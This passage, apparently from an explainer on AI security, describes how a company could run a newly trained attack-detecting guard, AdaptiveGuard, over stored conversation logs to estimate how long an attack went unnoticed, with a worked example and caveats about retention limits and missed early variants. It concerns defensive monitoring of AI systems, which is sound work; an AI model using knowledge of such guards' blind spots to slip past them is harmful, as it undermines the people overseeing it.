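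A company could do better with its own logs. After training a guard to recognise a new attack, it can run that guard over stored conversations and look for the earliest match. If the first match is from 3 May and the security team confirmed the attack on 24 May, the discovery delay was at least 21 days. The true delay could be longer, because privacy rules limit how long companies can keep conversations and the guard may miss early, cruder versions of the attack. The calculation needs no new technology, and a guard as fast as AdaptiveGuard could search a million stored prompts in less than three hours.
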